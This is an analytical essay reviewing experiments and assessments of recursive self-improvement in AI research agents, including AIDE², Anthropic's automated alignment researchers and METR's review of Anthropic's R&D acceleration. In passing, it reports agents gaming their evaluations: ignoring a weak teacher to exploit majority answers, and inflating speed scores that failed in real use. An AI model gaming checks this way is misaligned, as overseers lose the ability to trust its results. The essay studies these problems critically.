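The system's score on the public leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and finally 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries when Shi and colleagues wrote. Nobody intervened between the first set-up and the final submission.

Shi and colleagues are most impressed by a change the system made after its third round. In that round, the agents raised the system's internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score barely moved. For the fourth round, the planning agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower them while helping on the leaderboard. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose. They call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The decision was sensible, but people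 had already told the planning agent, in its permanent instructions, that the leaderboard was authoritative and that the gap between the two scores was worth watching.

The agents also looked at the leaderboard after every round, so the leaderboard was not an independent test of the final model. Shi and colleagues ran the four rounds only once.

The failure of an early version is the most interesting part for RSI. In that version, specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, like a human research team. Small unnoticed variations piled up along with the intended changes, until nobody could tell which changes had helped. Shi and colleagues got good results only after they removed most of what could have compounded. They made every round start again from the same human-written base and carried over only the plan and a log of findings. The trained model never helped to run the next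 round.

### An AI research agent that rewrites AI research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco AI for improving AI agents' ability to do AI research. The system has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets some working code, a measure to improve and a fixed amount of money. One task might be to train a model for a prediction problem, and another to improve the harness of a different agent. The agent tries out changes, guided by a score it can see, and hands in one solution. The system then scores that solution on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score,

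g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where r₁ is the score on the first task and T is the number of tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and rewrites the best version so far. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the version to beat. All versions have the same budget for a given task, so a higher grade has to come from spending the money better.

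The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. Its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent alternates between five strategies, including a cautious one and an aggressive one, and uses a short summary of its history instead. By the end of a run, its prompts are 7 to 50 times shorter, which often leaves room for more attempts. The loop also fixed a bug in one of its own tests that had let a single failed case crash the whole evaluation.

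Seven accepted rewrites may sound like steady progress, but some of them could be luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out how many changes a loop would accept if none of them helped. Test scores are noisy, so the first useless proposal has one chance in two of beating the original. The next has one chance in three of beating both, and so on. For 99 proposals the expected number of accepted changes is

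1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

By the same arithmetic, a loop that made no progress would accept seven or more about one time in nine. Weco's two other complete runs accepted two and four. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is probably not quite true here, but it shows that the count alone is weak evidence of progress.

Srikanth and colleagues have better evidence, because they also tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection.

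| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

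The final agent beats the starting agent on all four by more than noise would explain. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench, suggestive on WeatherBench 2 and small enough to be chance on the other two. The weather forecasting result is the most surprising, because nothing in the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting.

The agents also cheated less, though nobody had selected them for this. On a separate set of programming tasks, Srikanth and colleagues checked whether code that ran faster in a test was also faster in real use. The starting agent's gains mostly failed to carry over in 55% of cases, and the final agent's in 32%.

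### Did the later rounds get better at improving?

The benchmark results suggest that they didn't, since nearly all of the gain had come by step 47, apart from a further rise on ALE-Bench. But the improver never changed, so the shrinking gains don't show that it had stopped getting better. Weco's human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote every rewrite. The research agents it rewrote ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, and played no part in writing the next version. The eight-day run therefore shows one agent improving another, which is less than the title implies.

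Srikanth and colleagues recognised this and ran what they call an ignition test. They had both the evolved agent from step 47 and the human-built agent rewrite agents. Both started from the same code, and each did three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got near its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. This could be the first sign that the evolved agent is better at improving agents, but three runs each are too few to tell, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

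Both agents started from the same code, and without that the comparison would mean little. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can add 0.1 to A or 0.8 to B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later improver appears to be eight times as good, though the two are equally good and B was easier to improve. In an ordinary run, the system and its improver change together, so even a very long record of rising scores can't separate their effects. A swap test solves this by having an earlier and a later improver each work on the same system with the same budget.

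Chen and colleagues looked for such tests in 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of those made some related comparison, but only 4 ran a swap test with identical starting points and equal budgets. An AI assistant read all the studies first and made a fair number of mistakes, but an independent coder checked these comparisons separately, so this is one of the more reliable figures in the audit.

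Three of the four swap tests favoured the later improver, and the fourth was mixed. In a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of the system and the updated improver added 7.2. This is direct evidence that an AI system improved its ability to improve. But it covers only one step, so it doesn't show whether the next improver would be better by as much.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gave less direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues argued that rewriting an agent is a programming task, so a better programmer should also be a better self-improver. To support this, they ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that letting the improver change helped, but by then the two runs were modifying different agents, so the experiment did not compare improvers on the same agent.

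*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument outside programming. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had not become better at generating improved agents for grading answers to hard mathematics problems. The paper's new system can also edit the part of itself that proposes changes, and it added a memory and a way to track its own performance. After working on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, it was better at producing mathematics graders, a task it had not worked on before.

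Chen and colleagues, working from versions available in mid-October, did not count this as a swap test because the practised system had brought its problem-solving code along with its improver. The 3 November version of *Hyperagents* reports an experiment that separates the two and attributes nearly all of the benefit to the improver. If this holds up, it is probably the best evidence so far that a better improver can carry over to a new subject. The underlying models were still frozen, and Zhang, Zhao and their colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

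In studies that report gains round by round, the gains tend to shrink. *The Trinity* (2026) describes a system that refines its own modules and training exercises. Its average score on unfamiliar benchmarks rose from 42.1 to 64.1 over four rounds. The first round added 15.6 points, and the other three added 6.4 in total. On average, each gain was about 0.3 times the one before, far below the ratio of 1 that lasting growth would need. This doesn't look like the start of an intelligence explosion, though the ratio is only a rough guide because points on a test get harder to win as the score rises.

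### Research with and without a score

All these systems had a metric to improve. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic also gave its agents a metric but let them choose their methods. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. This is a stand-in for people trying to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The metric was the share of a performance gap that a method closes. If the weak teacher scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70 has closed half the gap.

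Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could share findings, closed 97% of it in another five days. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and cost around $18,000. This is an impressive result on a real research problem, though the agents worked far more hours than two people could have in a week.

The best method worked less well on other tasks and models. It closed 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on programming. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it made no statistically significant difference. The agents had developed the method on two small open models, and Anthropic thought they had probably exploited features specific to those models and datasets. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics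 problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents less specific goals in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They took two research questions from unpublished papers so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

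The sample was only two questions, and researchers may judge work harshly on a problem they have already solved their own way. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's experiment is informative. Agents beat skilled people when they had a score showing which ideas were working. Without a score, they could still write and run experiments, but they didn't produce research that experts would accept. Fully autonomous RSI would need AI that can produce such research without a score.

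### Were the budgets too small?

Most of these experiments were cheap, which may limit what we can conclude from them. A two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000, according to The Decoder, while the largest AI companies spend billions. Large language models did many things that small ones showed little sign of, and self-improvement might likewise work better at a larger scale than these experiments suggest.

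The objection is strongest where a limited budget restricted what a system could change. Zhang, Hu and their colleagues wanted their agents to retrain the underlying model, but left this for later because of the expense. An experiment in which the model stays fixed gives little evidence about what would happen if it could change too. Money also limited the ignition test to 3 runs on each side. With 30, the uncertainty would have been about a third as large, and Weco might have had a clear answer.

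More money doesn't remove the noise, though, if the experiments grow along with the budget. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that a training run on their 30-billion-parameter model costs a thousand times as much as a run on a GPT-2-sized model. Karpathy's agent could repeat a five-minute run as often as needed, but a company testing changes to a frontier model may only be able to afford one attempt. A longer search also produces more false successes. Chen and colleagues calculate that 1,000 useless proposals lead to an average of 6.5 accepted changes, while 99 useless proposals lead to 4.2.

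Harness improvements may also help less as models get better. On ALE-Bench, Weco's final harness helped every model that Srikanth and colleagues tried, and Gemini 3 Flash with that harness beat Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5 with the original one. But on MLE-Bench, the new harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance.

Cost also doesn't fully explain why so few studies ran a swap test. Most of the studies that claimed a better improver ran some comparison, but not one that could show whether the improver was better. Small budgets are a good reason not to rule out compounding, but they aren't evidence that it would appear with larger budgets.

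### What a project can conclude

Most of the experiments show real improvement, and a few show some improvement in the ability to improve.

| Experiment | Did the gains hold up outside the original tests? | Did the system get better at improving? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, with other models and on another benchmark | Perhaps, within programming |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, in Google's own data centres | Nobody tested this |
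| Karpathy's autoresearch | Yes, on a larger model | No, the agent stayed the same |
| A-Evolve-Training | Unclear, since the agents consulted the leaderboard | The plan changed, but there was no comparison |
| AIDE² | Yes, on four benchmarks | Inconclusive |
| MetaRSI | Yes, on hidden data | Yes, over one step |
| *Hyperagents* | Yes, on hidden tasks | Yes, in a new subject, but with no sign of acceleration |
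| Anthropic's agents | In part, but not on a production model | Nobody tested this |
| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | No, experts rejected the results | Nobody tested this |

A company that wants AI-assisted research could use several of these methods now. It would need a problem with a reliable score and a hidden test to catch cheating, but a fixed improver would be enough.

A company that wants RSI has a harder time telling whether it is succeeding. It could run a loop like Weco's for years, accepting changes and seeing scores rise, and still have an improver no better than the one it started with. To find out, it would have to run a swap test on each new generation, which takes a lot of compute. Weco's ignition test took six runs of 50 steps, three times as many steps as the run that produced the agent being tested. A manager with a product to ship would be tempted to skip the test, and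 an executive who had promised RSI might not want to know the result.

The company would also have to loosen the restrictions that made these experiments work. Shi and colleagues got reliable results by starting every round afresh, and Srikanth and colleagues did so by keeping the grades and the rule for accepting changes out of the agents' reach. Zhang, Hu and their colleagues caught the deleted markers because a person read the code. In fully autonomous RSI, AI would eventually do the judging as well, and the project would need another way to tell whether a system had become better at improving AI or had only learned to score well.

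## How far have the large AI companies got?

The largest AI companies can pay for experiments that a start-up like Weco could not, but they publish much less about the results. The most detailed outside account of one of these companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do and reviews developers' claims about risk. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. It did not find that Claude was developing its successors without people.

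### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Together they put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they worked from records and conversations and did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

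Anthropic did not pay METR, though it gave the team free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose the cuts and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material, which they did. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

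Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could worsen the risks by showing other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but either would justify the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its lead.

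Anthropic also dropped part of the review before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, which would have shown what Anthropic uses some of its resources for.

### The benchmark estimate

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR put each Claude model's score on a timeline. For models that Anthropic never released, it used the date when most employees could start using them. It then compared the slope of the line before and after October 2025:

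acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before).

Anthropic's recent rate of progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a LessWrong commenter who redrew METR's chart, reads the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how the index converts test results into ability. A rise from 90% to 95% on a test is a small gain in ability if the remaining questions are only slightly harder than the rest, and a large gain if they are much harder. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

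METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the technical document that accompanied Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to the newer models it added. Three of these unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Someone who looked only at public releases would therefore have seen less of the change.

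METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers, and the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

METR's overall judgement also took the redacted evidence into account. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The index consists of tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the tasks on which the experimental systems did best, so the acceleration on messier work could be smaller. It could also be larger, since METR found signs that the index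 had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, mentions that scores in mathematics have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### One jump or a faster pace?

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same chart differently. As Rodriguez explains it, Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models. A bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability, which makes a straight line drawn through it too steep. After allowing for the jump, Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4.

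On the rough figures from the redrawn chart, Anthropic gained 29 points in a year, compared with its old rate of 15. If 7.5 of those points came from a single jump due to one unusually large model, the remaining 21.5 would be about 1.4 times the old rate. Anthropic would still have got faster, but most of the apparent doubling would have come from that jump and would not recur every year.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. They were the part that Anthropic had not redacted, and METR said the redacted evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Ord has refuted METR, but it doesn't show that Ord has misread the chart, which is most of the evidence the public has.

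The newest models are some evidence against a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the trend. After such a jump, later models should have returned to the old slope, and METR thought that a lasting change fitted them better. Both could have happened. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well. This was an informal exercise, for which dprkay had Claude redraw the charts, but it shows that several explanations can fit so few data points.

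METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't quite rule out Ord's explanation, because a company's training compute could grow at the same average rate for years but in large steps, with a steep rise in ability after each. Unlike Ord, METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute, so it could have checked for this.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
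|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under METR's other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's figure before METR added newer models | 1.7 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Ord's, with a one-off jump for Mythos | About 1.4 |
| dprkay's, with a jump and a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, but perhaps nearer 1.3 or 3 |

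METR got 1.4 by changing the set of models and Ord got it by changing the shape of the line, so the match is a coincidence. All the estimates are above 1, so it is fairly safe to say that Anthropic has sped up. On the public evidence alone, 1.4 is about as defensible as 1.9. The case for a full doubling depends mainly on trusting METR's reading of data that it can't show.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

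METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

Part of the public case is that the acceleration began in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it has lasted so long.

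In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist gives a reason to doubt the argument from persistence. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The coding agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps the same advance in training reached Anthropic a year later.

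If so, a change in training method can make progress faster for years, and the persistence of Anthropic's acceleration is weak evidence that AI caused it. The theory also explains why each company seems to have sped up only once. But it does little to address METR's claim, based partly on the redacted evidence, that AI's share has grown since late 2025. It is the best rival explanation for how the acceleration began, but it explains less fully why the acceleration continues.

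Even if the 80% is right, AI alone would not have doubled the pace. Let A be the overall acceleration, so that A = 2 means twice the earlier rate. There are two natural ways to give AI 80% of the credit. If the causes add up, AI supplies 80% of the increase, and the pace with AI's contribution alone would be

1 + 0.8 × (A − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

If the causes multiply, as when each new employee also gets better tools, AI's contribution is

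A^0.8 = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74,

and the other causes supply a further factor of 1.15, since 1.74 × 1.15 ≈ 2.

| Overall acceleration | AI alone, if causes add | AI alone, if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The choice between adding and multiplying matters much less than the uncertainty about the overall acceleration. For AI alone to double the pace, the overall acceleration would have to be a factor of 2.25 with adding, or about 2.4 with multiplying. Both figures are within METR's range but above its best guess.

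These figures compare Anthropic's progress with its own past, not with what it would be achieving now without AI. METR notes that research tends to bring diminishing returns, so progress without AI might have slowed. If it would have slowed to 0.8 times the earlier rate, a company now progressing at twice the earlier rate is going 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI. AI could therefore have a larger effect than these figures suggest, though nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it.

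Anthropic's employees think AI helps them a great deal. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls very little weight.

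Making a programmer 12 times as fast can speed up a whole project much less. Suppose a researcher spends four days writing the code for an experiment and then waits ten days for a training run. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, it takes about a third of a day, and the project shrinks from 14 days to a little over 10, which is about 1.4 times as fast. The researcher can start other experiments during the wait, but those need computing power too.

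Records of work are better evidence than polls, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure nevertheless implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

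In one common type of economic model, the gain from 8 times as much code is 8^a, where a is the share of coding in the original job. If coding was half of the job, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If it was a quarter, the gain is about 1.7. If agents write code at twice the necessary length, the effective increase in code is only 4 times, and the gains fall to 2 and 1.4. Kwa's conclusion is possible, but the amount of merged code isn't enough to establish it without better information about the code's value.

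### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing risks from its own models, sets a threshold for the speed of its research called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026 as two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be "twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate" from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI automation is plausibly responsible, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

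According to this summary, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration, but AI does not have to account for the whole doubling. An overall figure of 2 with 80% of the increase due to AI would therefore probably meet the threshold, although AI's own contribution is only 1.74 or 1.8. It would not meet a stricter threshold that counted only AI's contribution.

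The multiple also depends on the baseline. METR measured its baseline from March 2024 to October 2025, and gave reasons to think that Anthropic's progress had been unusually slow in its early years. A baseline from a faster earlier period would be stricter and would lower the multiple. But Claude was already helping with some code by 2025, so the pace before AI contributed much may have been slower than METR's baseline. Using that slower pace would raise the multiple.

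METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, writing that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not "adequately support its conclusion". Anthropic had relied on a survey of employees about how they used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

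METR also objected in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate the research before it could fully automate it. Six months later METR concluded that such an acceleration was probably happening. Any company that watches only for full automation could miss a doubling in the speed of its research.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further gains. Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

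METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Since the true figure could be 1.3 or 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered only because it let Anthropic truthfully write "less than 2" in public. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more, and said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

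In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold measures how fast capabilities are rising, and a company can cross it while its current models are still fairly safe.

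Accounts of what Anthropic told investors about the threshold differ, apparently because the company changed its share prospectus during November. On 6 November, Cotra quoted a version from earlier that week in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Rodriguez, writing after METR's report, describes a later filing in which Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold. By her account, the company based this on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

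Anthropic's position therefore changed from "imminently" at the start of the month to "crossed" later. The change didn't necessarily require a sudden jump in its research, since the policy also counts progress the company expects.

This statement appears in a prospectus, so it is stronger evidence than most of what developers say about self-improvement. But it is evidence about speed, and a company can double its pace while people still choose every important experiment. The statement therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's caution elsewhere in its filings about letting Claude build frontier models without human oversight.

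### What Claude does, and what people still do

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that, in the same period, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. All these figures come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has audited them.

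A 52-fold gain on one piece of code is much smaller than a 52-fold gain in training. As with AlphaEvolve, people chose the task and how to score it, so the test doesn't show whether Claude can decide which part of the training process most needs improvement.

The share of research that Claude "leads" is a more direct measure of who does the work. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though none of this work was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, which makes it easier to rate many of them but means that one AI system helped judge how much another had done.

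According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and that the work could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months makes this projection worth taking seriously. But companies usually hand over the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter could take much longer than the first.

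METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life", or early hints that AI might do this before long. For now they mostly use Claude as an assistant. One of them said that people had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing what worked. In that example, people still supply the ideas, and Claude makes it less work to test them all.

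Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have found that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda. Companies could have secret systems that do, and Anthropic did have more capable models than it had released. But METR saw data on several of these models and still reported no highly significant autonomous work in the most important parts of training. Anthropic, at least, probably has no AI that runs its own research programme.

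OpenAI says it has reached its target of an automated research intern. The intern works under human direction, so this too is a claim about AI-assisted research, and OpenAI itself judged that the system met the definition. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is "making strong progress" towards its next target, an automated researcher by March 2028. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its findings can't confirm this.

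### One doubling or the first of many?

A doubled pace could mean that AI has given Anthropic a single lasting boost, or that the gains have started to compound. Suppose two companies each make one unit of progress a year before their researchers start to use AI heavily. AI doubles the first company's pace once, so its yearly totals run 1, 2, 2, 2. At the second, each better model doubles the pace again, and the totals run 1, 2, 4, 8. After one year of faster progress, both companies have a record of 1, 2, so their benchmark scores would not show which company's gains were compounding.

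Anthropic's public record has only just reached that point. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which would favour the second pattern. It also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more information. METR has little confidence in the result, and Anthropic redacted the details.

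Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He is right that nothing METR found rules this out, and some careful forecasters have moved toward his view. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said after reading METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. But the extrapolation assumes that the speed-up will keep growing and that AI will learn to do the parts of research that people still do. METR's report makes the first assumption more plausible, but provides only early hints for the second.

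Another year of scores would help show whether the pace has doubled and held steady or is still rising, as long as the tests can still measure the difference. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are already close to their limits. If models reach the top score on a test, their measured progress will slow even if the research is still getting faster.

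## Could the capability arrive without being the goal?

Programmers at other companies pay to use the same AI that has probably sped up Anthropic's research. A company could therefore make a coding tool for its customers and then find that its own researchers work faster with it. Writers on AI have also long discussed a stranger possibility, in which an AI system with some unrelated goal improves itself because a more capable system would be better at achieving that goal. In both cases RSI would arrive without anyone setting out to build it, but there is much better evidence for the first.

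### From finishing lines to running experiments

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict ordinary text, and found that it could also write short programs. The company then trained another model, Codex, on public code. In 2021 GitHub used Codex in Copilot, a tool that suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. Copilot saved programmers some typing, but they still had to decide what the program should do, run it and, if it failed, work out why.

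Coding agents took over much of the work of running and fixing code. Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, and OpenAI released an agent that it again called Codex. Such an agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Most customers wanted this for ordinary software, but machine-learning experiments follow much the same cycle. A researcher edits the training code, runs it, reads the logs and decides what to change next. An agent that can repair an online shop's checkout page already has many of the skills needed for this work, although it may have to wait hours for a result and will need access to expensive chips. Karpathy's autoresearch used a coding agent to run such experiments.

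### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own development

OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (February 2026) described the new model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Early versions of the model helped staff train and release later ones. Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, and to build tools that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. Engineers used it to adapt the harness and find bugs affecting users.

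In another case, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex was getting done per turn, and the model did nearly all of the analysis itself. It wrote simple text searches to estimate how often users had to clarify a request and whether they seemed pleased, ran them over all the session logs from early testing, and wrote a report.

Some headlines said that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called this an overstatement, because other software companies were already using AI for similar jobs, such as debugging, managing releases and handling test results. The correction is fair, but it also supports the by-product argument. If much of model development is ordinary software work, then a tool made for that work will speed it up.

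OpenAI's own tests suggest limits to how much the model could contribute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document published the same day, concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. One of the two tests behind this conclusion used 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model had to find the cause of each problem from the code and records of past experiments. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A month later, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that OpenAI's best model solved only 8% of these problems.

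GPT-5.3-Codex improved a great deal on tests closer to what customers do. Its score for working in a computer's command line rose from 64% to 77.3%, and its score for operating an ordinary desktop rose from 38.2% to 64.7%. This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had developed the model mainly for customers, though a moderate improvement in research skill could easily fail to show up on 20 very hard problems.

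### Drexler's piecemeal automation

The engineer Eric Drexler had described this kind of progress several years earlier. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued against the common assumption that RSI would take the form of a single agent rewriting itself. He thought it would come from automating AI research one task at a time, and he put the argument in three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
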